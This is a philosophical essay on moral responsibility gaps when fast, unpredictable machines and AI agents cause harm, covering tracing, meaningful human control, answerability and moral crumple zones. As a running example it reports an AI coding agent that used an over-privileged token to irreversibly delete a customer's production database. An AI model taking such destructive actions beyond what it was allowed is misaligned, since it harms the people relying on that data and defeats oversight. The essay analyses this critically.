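A spring gun rigged to a door fires when someone opens it, and nobody can stop the gun once the door moves. This does not excuse the person who set it up, because they knew what it would do. They may not have known who would open the door or when, but nobody would accept that as a defence. Foreseeing the type of harm is enough here, which suggests that Matthias asks for too much by requiring that someone could have predicted the particular event.

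The pump's owner had two chances to prevent the flood, once when setting the timer and again at any time during the weekend. Without the second chance, the pump would be much like the spring gun. The owner could no longer be blamed for failing to intervene during the weekend, but would still be to blame for setting the timer.

Perhaps nobody could have foreseen what the hiring system would learn. But there is plenty of time to find out, and once people notice the pattern, or ought to have noticed it, they are responsible for continuing to use the system. If the pattern is undetectable, there may be a gap in responsibility, however slow the system is.

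The case for a gap in blameworthiness is strongest when a machine is both fast and unpredictable. Its unpredictability makes it harder to show that anyone knew enough beforehand, and its speed removes the last chance to notice and correct what it does. So speed alone does not seem to produce a gap, though it does mean that nobody can be blamed for failing to correct the act.

In one respect, speed makes blame easier to justify. Suppose a system makes a harmful mistake once in a million actions. If it acts once a minute, that is about one mistake every two years, and the people running it might honestly regard the first as a fluke. If it acts a thousand times a second, it makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. Anyone who knows the error rate should then expect mistakes, even though they cannot predict which actions will go wrong.

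People who deploy a fast machine usually know that it is fast, too. They therefore know in advance that they cannot rely on anyone stepping in, and this is a reason for more care before they start it. (Philosophers use the word *tracing* for grounding responsibility in an earlier choice of this kind.)

There is an exception when the speed itself comes as a surprise. A Railway customer who knew only about the dashboard's 48-hour delay might reasonably have expected the same two days to undo a deletion made by a program. That could excuse the customer, but it would not excuse Railway, which had set no delay for programs.

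### Which gaps does speed open?

So far the question has been who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that this is only one of four problems that people confuse by calling them all "the responsibility gap".

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap in blameworthiness the *culpability gap*. Their example is a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences may all have contributed. Each may have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. They point out that large bureaucracies produced this problem long before machines could learn. When a machine is fast, people can also say they had no time to act, but for the reasons above this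 excuse should worry us only if the machine was also unpredictable.

There is a *moral accountability gap* when people can no longer explain to each other why they acted as they did. This is close to a gap in answerability. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. This happens because the system is opaque, and slowing it down would not help, since explanations come afterwards, when there is usually time for them. Speed does limit what people can explain, though. If nobody considered a particular action before the machine took it, people can give their reasons for allowing that type of action, but not for that action.

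Public officials have a more formal duty to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a *public accountability gap* when software moves decisions from case workers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and out of public view. Speed seems mostly irrelevant to this gap, because an agency can publish or hide its reasons whether the decision took a millisecond or a year.

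Finally, an *active responsibility gap* arises when people are unaware of their prospective obligations, or unable or unwilling to fulfil them. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that limiting the harm done by its products is not her job. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but lacks the training, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors, to use a new weapon lawfully. Speed does not cause this gap either, but it makes the consequences worse. An alert operator may be able to make up for a careless designer if the machine is slow, but nobody can if it is fast. For fast machines, I worry about this gap more than the others, although it gets much less attention than blame.

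John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, has described a further *retribution gap*. People who suffer a serious harm often want someone punished, but when a machine caused the harm, there may be no appropriate person to punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's concern that people may then look for a scapegoat. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* rightly treats the retribution gap as a separate problem. Wanting to punish someone is not evidence that anyone deserves it, and nobody is likely to want revenge for a long wait at a lift, even if Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for it.

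### Is there really a gap?

Lauwaert and Oimann argue against the idea that people must have control at the time of a harm to be responsible for it. Suppose that a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. If this is right, responsibility depends on what people knew beforehand, and being unable to intervene during the nine seconds at PocketOS is no more of an excuse than the seizure. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there could still be a gap in responsibility if the harm was unforeseeable.

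They are less convincing when they apply this to the occupant of a self-driving car, whom they consider responsible for a crash because everyone knows that such cars can hit people. Everyone knows this about ordinary cars too, so by that standard even the most careful driver could be punished after any accident. The man with epilepsy took an unusually large risk, whereas the occupant of a self-driving car may be taking a smaller risk than they would by driving. So their example shows that someone can be blamed without having control at the time, but not that foreseeing a possible harm is enough for blame.

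Other critics focus on the claim that nobody had the relevant knowledge. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) accept that gaps are real but note that ignorance is no excuse for people who did not take enough care to find out. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Peter Königs goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". He attributes the harms in the usual examples to recklessness or malice by developers or users.

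If somebody was careless, that person is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. If everybody took proper care, the harm looks like an ordinary accident, such as the collapse of a well-built bridge, and it isn't obvious that anyone should be to blame. Defenders of the gap therefore need a case in which everybody took proper care and the harm still seems different from an ordinary accident.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a test for identifying such harms. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he thinks there is a gap only if a very simple kind of agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Floods and bridges fail this test because they are not agents, and a spring gun presumably fails too. Sparrow's aircraft passes if nobody else is responsible for the bombing. But Himmelreich thinks someone is responsible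 in most cases, because some person had enough control when the case is properly described.

A defender of the gap can reply that the commander is responsible only for sending out a dangerous weapon, which is bad, but did not decide to kill prisoners, which would have been worse. I find this persuasive, but it suggests only that we may have less blame to assign than the harm seems to call for, not that nobody is to blame. *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap in this way, as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign and how much we think there should be.

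Himmelreich compares the machine with a human in its place, but for very fast machines it is unclear which human we should imagine. If a human driver swerves by reflex and hits a cyclist, we usually excuse the driver, who had no time to think. If an automated car does the same, a human in its place would not have been to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. The answer changes if we imagine a human who had time to consider the options, as the car's designers did.

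Few people in this debate think today's machines can themselves be to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann agree with Sparrow that an agent can be responsible only if blame or punishment can affect it. They don't rule out that machines could one day meet this condition. They imagine a scientist replacing every cell in a person's body with a microchip that does the same work, and ask whether it would still be absurd to say that a machine could feel pain. But they add that feeling pain would not be enough, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them morally responsible for breaking a vase.

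### Would a gap matter?

Some of these philosophers argue that a gap would be less of a problem than it sounds. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created one, partly because responsibility involves more than blame. Even if nobody is to blame, people can still owe the victims an explanation. But the survey points out that someone can be answerable without anyone being blameworthy, so an explanation would not satisfy a victim who wanted an admission of guilt.

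Lauwaert and Oimann consider two purposes of blame. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, and a technical repair may be enough to do this. Railway's decision to extend its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs is an example, since it protects customers regardless of who was at fault. The other purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, but Lauwaert and Oimann argue that other practices, such as a funeral, can do this too.

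The point about prevention is only partly right. Somebody has to want to make the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful. A funeral shows that a person mattered, but not that anyone wronged them, since people who die of old age have funerals too.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option does serious harm, letting a machine choose can sometimes spare people a burden that they would find very hard to bear. This argument has little bearing on most harms that happen too fast to stop, such as the deletion of a customer's database, because they don't arise from a choice between serious harms.

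Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss another view, from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms. They think this is tolerable if the technology reduces overall risk, the risk to each person is as low as possible, and failures are as rare as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that this view comes close to assuming what we need to find out. People disagree about what reasonable care involves for AI systems, whereas we roughly know what it involves for bridges.

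Oimann and Tollon (2025) point out in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this is familiar from older arguments about responsibility. Even before learning machines existed, for example, it was difficult to decide whether we can blame people for the results of a risk they knowingly took.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon*, published in April 2026, tries to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. It considers groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and assumes that any acceptable way of assigning responsibility satisfies four axioms:

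- *Attributability:* only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- *Foreseeability bound:* nobody's share of the responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- *Non-vacuity:* at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness:* the shares add up to exactly 1.

It makes three further assumptions about the group. The first is that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and a policy of its own. The second is that participants can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if their actions affect it. The third is that any feedback within the group dies down, so the group's behaviour settles.

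Now take a loop of *n* participants that includes both humans and AI agents, each responding to the others. The paper gives each AI agent a score for autonomy between 0 and 1, which is higher the more often the agent acts without human approval and the less its beliefs depend on its supervisor's. Let *λ* be the lowest score in the loop. The paper argues that for some outcomes, which only members of the loop can affect, nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − *λ*. Nobody's share can exceed this either, so

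total responsibility ≤ *n*(1 − *λ*).

Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible if *λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three with *λ* = 0.7, for example, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The theorem's axioms rule out much of what critics of the gap believe, though they do not assume its conclusion outright. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and the man dies. The probability of this was one in six, so under the foreseeability bound, which is one of the axioms, the killer bears at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so at least five sixths of the responsibility is missing, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Nearly everyone would say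 the killer is entirely to blame. The axiom wrongly ties how much blame a person deserves for risking a harm to how likely the harm was.

Completeness is also contestable, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to be divided among people. If two people together push a stranger off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. The paper mentions a legal rule under which each of several defendants is liable for the whole of a harm, which is hard to reconcile with shares that add up to 1. It also acknowledges that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole.

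The proof also has a problem. It relies on the claim that participants cannot foresee an outcome with high probability if their information reveals little about it. But anyone can foresee an outcome that happens 95% of the time, even with no information about the particular case. An appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main result omits it. The paper acknowledges that its tests on 3,000 simulated groups check only whether the model is consistent with itself, so they do not resolve this problem.

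The theorem has no variable for speed. It also applies only if humans and AI agents respond to each other within the same cycle of decisions, so it doesn't apply to a machine that finishes before anyone can respond. The PocketOS deletion was a one-way process during its nine seconds, from the agent to Railway's system to the data. According to the paper, one-way processes never make it impossible to assign responsibility, however autonomous the machine is. The revolver is also a counterexample to that claim, if we accept the paper's axioms.

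## Responsibility for the earlier decision to let the machine act

When a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it, people can still be responsible for what they did beforehand. Philosophers have defended this idea in two main ways. One is tracing, which bases blame for the harm on an earlier choice the person could control. The other is answerability without fault, under which someone who took every reasonable precaution may still owe the victims an explanation.

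### The drunk driver

Suppose a driver is too drunk to brake in time and hits a child. At that moment she has little control over the car and may barely know what she is doing. Nearly everyone still blames her for the injury, because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

Responsibility can be traced to a person's earlier choice only if she had control over that choice and could have foreseen that it might lead to this type of harm. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes cases in which a driver is not responsible because someone secretly drugged her tea or tampered with her brakes. Responsibility then traces back to whoever did that.

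Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that the drunk driver both brings about her loss of control by drinking and acts despite it by getting into the car. Porter thinks that the people who develop and use autonomous systems do both, but acting despite the loss of control can be enough for blame. If a stranger spikes a man's drink and the man drives despite feeling dizzy, he is to blame for driving even though he did not cause the dizziness. A company that buys a finished AI agent is often in his position, because it chose to use an agent that others had made too fast to supervise.

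The foresight condition is harder to apply. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule, 2016) opens with the real case of Elie Joseph Arsenault, who shot and killed his drinking partner, Harriet Hinckley, in June 1954. They had been drinking for days and had shared 11 pints of liquor, along with barbiturates. Everyone knows that drunk drivers hit people. It is less clear that Arsenault, when he started drinking, could have foreseen shooting Hinckley, though he could perhaps have foreseen becoming violent.

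Someone who rejects tracing can still blame Arsenault for getting so drunk with a gun within reach. On this view, a man who drank just as recklessly but hurt nobody is equally to blame. Likewise, a company that carelessly gives an agent too much access would be to blame for that, but not for the deletion that followed. It would be no more to blame than an equally careless company whose agent deleted nothing. Rejecting tracing therefore changes what we blame people for, and perhaps how much.

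### How much must a person foresee?

The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in "The Trouble with Tracing" that the foresight condition often fails. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, summarises him as arguing that in many cases where tracing seems to work, the person did not know enough at the earlier time to be responsible for the later act.

One of Vargas's examples is Jeff the Jerk, a middle-aged manager who is needlessly cruel to the employees he has to lay off. Cruelty has become so natural to him that he may be unable to act otherwise. He became like this because he decided as a teenager to imitate the popular jerks at school. But he could not have foreseen then that he would one day lay off these employees. If Jeff is responsible for his cruelty, tracing seems unable to explain why.

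The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *Truth About Tracing*. To challenge tracing, Vargas needs a case in which the person is responsible, lacked the usual control or knowledge at the time, and could not have foreseen the outcome earlier. Fischer and Tognazzini argue that none of his cases plausibly meets all three conditions. Young Jeff could not have foreseen the layoffs, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and they think it is enough that he could have foreseen the outcome in these general terms.

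There must be a limit to how coarse the description can be. Any parent can foresee that their child may someday hurt somebody, but this does not make parents responsible for everything their grown-up children do. A reasonable limit is that the description must be specific enough to give the person a reason to act differently at the time. "The agent might do something bad" is too vague, because it applies to every agent and points to no precaution except never using one. "The agent might destroy any data it can reach" is specific enough, because it gives the deployer a reason to restrict the agent's access and keep copies elsewhere.

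By this standard, most deployers are more like the drunk driver than like Jeff. They decide to use the specific machine that later causes the harm, and they do so months beforehand rather than decades. Vargas's objection has more force for developers of general-purpose models, who cannot know all the systems that customers will connect the models to, and for machines that keep learning after release. Timpe agrees with Fischer and Tognazzini that the problem is smaller than Vargas thinks, and argues that it shrinks once we look more closely at the knowledge that responsibility requires.

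### Knowing that nobody could intervene

In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a small child runs out from behind parked cars. Because of striped shadows from the trees, the car's sensors detect the child late, and the signal to take over gives Jacinta too little time. The car hits and injures the child.

Porter traces responsibility to Jacinta, the car's developers and the regulators who approved it, because all of them took part in the decision to delegate the driving. Porter argues that the machine takes the place of a human decision-maker and acts with the authority of the people who put it there, so we can attribute what it does to them as if they had done it themselves. Merely starting something would not be enough to make someone responsible for what follows. If I organise a cricket match and the ball knocks a fielder unconscious,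 for example, I am not responsible for the injury.

This alone does not mean that they are to blame. They are to blame if they were negligent, but Porter thinks they can be even without negligence, if the purpose of delegating does not justify the risk. A company could test a fast agent thoroughly and still fail this standard if the agent's only benefit was to save its staff a few clicks.

The comparison with acting personally fits the PocketOS deletion less well. Treating the deletion as if Crane had typed the command himself would ignore the difference between risking data and destroying it. Porter's standard for blame is more helpful because it focuses on the risk Crane took.

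Knowing that nobody could intervene matters to whether deploying a machine is culpable, because more of the machine's mistakes will end in harm. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in one job out of 1,000, and a supervisor catches nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm. One job in 10,000 then ends in harm. If the machine becomes too fast for the supervisor to catch anything, that rises to one job in 1,000. To keep the risk where it was, the deployer has to make the machine ten times more reliable or its average mistake a tenth as harmful.

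A deployer who knows that the supervisor can no longer help, but changes nothing else, has knowingly accepted ten times the risk. That may be culpable, depending on how bad the harm is and what the machine is for. The knowledge alone is not a fault. Everyone who fires a rifle knows that nobody can call back the bullet, and at a shooting range this is a reason to check the target, not to blame the shooter. But Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can oversee a machine properly, the duty to guard against harm requires delaying its deployment.

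Not knowing whether anyone could intervene does not automatically excuse deployers, because they may have had a duty to find out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have collision-avoidance systems, which take over in split-second emergencies. Van den Hoven argues that before entering such an environment, pilots should check, or have someone else check, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible for a collision he was later powerless to prevent.

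Pilots cannot inspect everything, though, and have to rely on engineers and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must not make these checks unduly difficult. Both duties apply to the token at PocketOS. Crane could have checked what the token authorised before storing it where an agent could read it, but Railway admitted that its process did not make the choice of token obvious. If a reasonable check would not have revealed the danger, the responsibility traces back to Railway rather than Crane.

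### Control without intervention

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent harm as well as identify who is responsible for it, so they ask what is required for *meaningful human control* of a machine that acts by itself. They build on Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to processes that include machines, and propose two necessary conditions for such control.

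The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test is what the system would do if the reasons were different. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a building, but not if there are children inside. A weapon that tracks this reason would attack if the building were empty and hold fire if children were inside. Finding the building empty and destroying it does not by itself show that the weapon meets the condition.

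Good test results can be misleading. One program trained to tell wolves from huskies classified new photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A deployer who tested the program only on similar photographs would have had no warning.

The *tracing condition* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This is related to the tracing that explains why we blame the drunk driver, but it applies to how people set up a system, so they can check that it is met before anything goes wrong.

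Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at the moment of action. An ordinary circuit breaker cuts off the electricity faster than anyone could reach a switch, yet it is plausibly under meaningful human control. It trips when the current is dangerous and not otherwise, and the engineers who make it understand what it does and that they will have to answer for it if it fails. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, treat the two conditions as matters of degree and add that people other than the driver can help to control an automated car, including its designers and the officials who make the traffic rules.

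On the morning of the deletion, PocketOS seems to have met neither condition. Railway's system would have deleted the volume whether or not anyone wanted it gone, so it did not track the owner's reasons. Railway later added a 48-hour delay, which improves the tracking because an owner who objects can now stop the deletion. As for the tracing condition, Crane knew that his customers would hold him responsible but did not understand what the token could do. Railway's engineers understood the token but presumably did not consider themselves responsible for what a customer's agent did with it.

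Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap when the people who understand a machine are not the people who accept responsibility for it. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar split between a carmaker that shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions and drivers who trust the car too much. But a carmaker that knows its customers trust its cars too much is at fault for relying on those customers. Someone may therefore be to blame for the lack of meaningful human control itself.

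Some critics insist on a human decision close to the moment of action. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack by an autonomous weapon. Roorda replies that commanders can keep enough control by following procedures such as NATO's when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people don't have to exercise control close to the moment of attack, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether enemies could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off immediately.

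Asaro's demand makes most sense when circumstances can change between the last human decision and the act. A missile that flies for 20 minutes may arrive after a school bus has stopped beside its target. When a gun fires a few milliseconds after a person approves the shot, circumstances have almost no time to change. So how long the act takes matters less here than how long ago a person last considered it. The command at PocketOS took nine seconds, but the decision about where to keep the token came earlier, and nobody had considered this particular deletion.

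Other objections concern the conditions themselves. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) points out that the relevant reasons may not favour any single action. If two job applicants are strong in different ways, a hiring system could respond perfectly to the reasons and still have to pick one of them. The paper also notes that the theory deliberately leaves open what it means to understand a system, which might take only knowledge of how it usually behaves or expert knowledge of its inner workings. Knowing how a machine usually behaves seems too little when nobody can interrupt it, because nobody will be able to correct it if it does something else.

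It is also unclear whose reasons the system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is clearly culpable. However, as Baum and colleagues report, the philosopher Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track the reasons that really count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, the commander's weapon was not under meaningful human control, though the commander would hardly be less guilty.

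### The lorry driver

Tracing and meaningful human control leave a difficult case, in which everyone understood the machine, took proper care and chose sensibly, but the machine still did harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a similar example without AI, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams was interested in the driver's *agent-regret*, the special sorrow of having been the one who did it.

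Tracing finds nothing to blame the driver for, because going to work that morning was not a reckless choice. But Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that he is responsible in another sense, which Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*. Someone is answerable in this way for a harm if

1. they caused it or contributed to causing it, and
2. they had a prospective obligation to guard against that type of harm.

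The driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and all drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions. He did everything this obligation required, but Kiener thinks he is answerable anyway.

Kiener borrows the word "strict" from law, where it means that responsibility does not depend on fault. Evidence of care makes no difference to strict legal liability, but the lorry driver can use it to show that he does not deserve blame. He owes the child's parents an explanation of why he acted as he did, an assurance that he was careful and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. If he was not at fault, a sentence or two may be enough. A bystander could tell the parents what happened, but only the driver can give his own reasons and justify what he did. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he was careful.

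The argument for this starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they have reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but did not should take them tomorrow. If that is impossible, the parent should make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. This applies even if the parent was justified in staying at home.

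Kiener applies this to the lorry driver. The driver took precautions to avoid hitting anyone, but he has hit a child. He can no longer prevent that, so he should do the next best thing. Telling the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him would be callous and disrespectful, and so would add a further harm. Answering the parents avoids this, and Kiener concludes that it is at least part of what the driver ought to do. He presents this as the best explanation of our reactions rather than a conclusive proof.

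The weakest step is the claim that the driver has left something undone. If his obligation was to drive carefully, he met it, so no unmet reason remains. If his obligation was never to hit anyone, he failed to meet it, but it is odd to say that people have obligations they may be unable to meet however hard they try. Kiener answers that the driver met his obligation but did not achieve its purpose. This seems a fair description of the accident, although it stretches Gardner's idea. The reaction to a callous driver supports the conclusion better and does not depend on Gardner.

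*Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) develops the theory at book length and draws partly on reverse burdens of proof, which require a criminal defendant to prove something the prosecution would normally have to disprove. A similar shift would help people harmed by a very fast machine, who usually cannot know what happened inside it or what precautions anyone took. If they had to prove fault before anyone owed them an explanation, many would never get one.

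### Two kinds of opportunity

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. One test is whether it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something to prevent the same outcome. The driver has nothing to change, because he drove well.

Baum and colleagues also report a more direct objection from Shoemaker, that people can be answerable for an act only if they had access to the reasons against it. Access requires both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. If the driver could not have seen the child coming, he had no such opportunity.

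If Shoemaker is right, a machine that acts too fast for people to intervene removes their answerability as well as their control. Nobody at PocketOS could respond during the nine seconds, however good their reasons for keeping the data.

Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but says there are two kinds. One is the opportunity to notice a reason and respond to it at the moment of action. The other is the earlier opportunity to take meaningful precautions against a type of harm. Taking precautions is also a way of responding to reasons, because people check their brakes for the same reason they brake for children. The lorry driver lacked the first kind of opportunity but had the second every time he serviced the lorry or chose his speed.

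Shoemaker could reply that the driver made full use of the earlier opportunity, so there is still nothing for him to answer for. But it makes sense to ask people how they used an opportunity even if they used it well. A tax inspector, for example, may demand receipts from someone whose tax return turns out to be perfect. The comparison is limited, because an inspector who has seen the receipts has no reason to ask again. If the parents already know that the driver was careful, they want an acknowledgement from him rather than information. So Kiener's reply works best when people don't yet know whether anyone was at fault, as is usually the case just after an accident involving AI.

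The reply also implies that nobody is answerable for a harm of a type that nobody could have taken any meaningful precaution against, since there was no earlier opportunity to prevent it either. Such harms should be rare with machines, because even when nobody can predict what a machine will do, somebody can usually restrict its access, test it for longer or decide not to use it.

### Too many people to ask

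If it is this easy to be answerable, many people will be. Kiener accepts this and argues that AI leads to *responsibility abundance* rather than a gap. In one example, Carol designed a car's software to speed up when the road is clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, who owns the car, bought fuel-efficient tyres with less grip on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener counts both Carol and Dan as answerable for the whole crash, along with any testers, regulators, designers and consultants who contributed.

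Each person can be fully responsible without being the only one. Kiener takes this point from Michael Zimmerman, who denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility should be proportionate to a person's causal contribution. Kiener thinks that a person either is answerable or is not, and that differences of degree affect only how strong the duty to answer is, and perhaps whom the victims should approach first.

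Kiener holds people answerable only if they actually contributed to the harm. Suppose Carol designed a faulty backup system that would have made the car speed up, but a glitch in Dan's settings made it speed up first. Under this requirement, only Dan is answerable for the crash. It seems right that only he must answer to the victims, but Carol's fault may be just as serious, and anyone who wants to prevent the next crash should examine her system too.

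Counting every small contribution creates a problem. The lorry driver's old driving instructor also contributed to the accident by helping him get his licence, and instructors surely have an obligation to guard against accidents. Yet nobody would call the instructor callous for not contacting the parents. Kiener's main evidence is that walking away would be callous, so the theory seems to hold only for people whose contribution was fairly close or substantial. When a fast machine causes harm, nobody is in the driver's position at that moment. The person who decided to use the machine in that setting comes closest, while a consultant who once advised on a risk model may be more like the instructor.

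Even with such a limit, too many people may be answerable. Suppose 300 people contributed to a system that harmed 50 customers, and each of them had to answer to each customer for half an hour. That would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Kiener describes this as a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Baum and colleagues regard it as a manageable problem about the order in which people should have to answer, which is easier than finding someone responsible where nobody is.

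One solution is for somebody to volunteer to be responsible. The problem with Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" was that volunteering cannot make a careful person guilty. But the philosopher David Enoch and Kiener have argued that people can *take responsibility* by declaring that they do. Enoch thinks the lorry driver is not responsible straight after the accident, but can and should make himself responsible. Kiener extended this to people in suitable positions when an autonomous weapon does harm.

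Many critics object that saying "I take responsibility" cannot create responsibility where there was none. Kiener can use strict answerability to reply that the volunteer was already answerable, as were many others, and that the declaration gives people permission to turn to the volunteer first. Singling out the volunteer is then no longer unfair, because the volunteer has agreed to it.

This works only if the volunteer is free to refuse. A company could make such a declaration part of a junior employee's job, and the employee would then make it for fear of losing the job. Answering also means giving one's own reasons, and a spokesperson who had no part in the decisions can only pass on other people's. An executive who approved the system is therefore a better choice than someone from the press office, because the executive can explain why the company thought the risk was worth taking.

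### Is an answer enough for the victims?

A victim may want more than an explanation. Kiener replies that if society had a fair and workable practice of holding people answerable, it is unclear what further purpose blame would serve. He accepts that blame may still be appropriate if the answers reveal that somebody was at fault, but he thinks we should not start by looking for someone to blame.

Kiener's argument is convincing when nobody was at fault. It concerns what victims are entitled to, so it can hold even if an honest explanation does not satisfy the dead child's parents.

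An answer matters partly because it can show that somebody was at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish between a justification, which shows that the person did nothing wrong, and an excuse, which admits that something was wrong but shows that it would be unfair to blame the person. Someone who can offer neither may be to blame. The research leader whose agent handles her correspondence might find that it has been turning down students' requests for supervision for weeks. She could justify this by defending the agent's priorities, or excuse it by explaining why she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. If she can say only that she never checked, she comes close to admitting guilt.

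Explanations can also become routine. A company can easily send the same message, "We took every precaution and are sorry for the inconvenience", after every accident. Victims need some way to test the explanation, such as access to the logs and to a record of what the company knew. Baum and colleagues argue that people affected by an agent should be able to see what it did and challenge it, but add that this requires recognised standing and resources, which a well-designed system cannot provide by itself.

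Gardner's argument seems to support doing more than explaining. The parent who could not take the children to the beach should first try to make it up to them, and apologising is a last resort. When Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings, he did the next best thing to keeping their records safe, and this was probably worth more to them than any explanation of his reasons. Kiener describes answering as only part of what people should do after causing harm. Baum and colleagues likewise leave open who must pay compensation and how.

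Being answerable also doesn't ensure that a company will explain itself. If Kiener is right, Cursor and Anthropic may well have owed the rental firms an explanation, as Crane and Railway did, but Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The rental firms could say they were entitled to an explanation, but they had no way to get it short of going to court.

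## Blaming the person who was meant to be watching

Even when many people owe the victims an answer, blame often falls only on the person who was supposed to be watching the machine. Sometimes that person deserves it, but some are only *nominal supervisors*, people an organisation has formally assigned to watch and stop a system without giving them the time, information or power to do so.

### Moral crumple zones

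A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had limited control over it, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

Elish distinguishes this kind of blame from ordinary scapegoating because the way a system is set up can produce it without anyone intending it. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one pilot had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Elish writes that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left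 only the crew to blame.

But the aircraft had also misled them. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, while its display led technicians to believe it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the machine.

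Calling an operator a "moral crumple zone" assumes that the blame is misplaced, so the term can't show that the operator was innocent. To show that, we need to know how much control the operator really had. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

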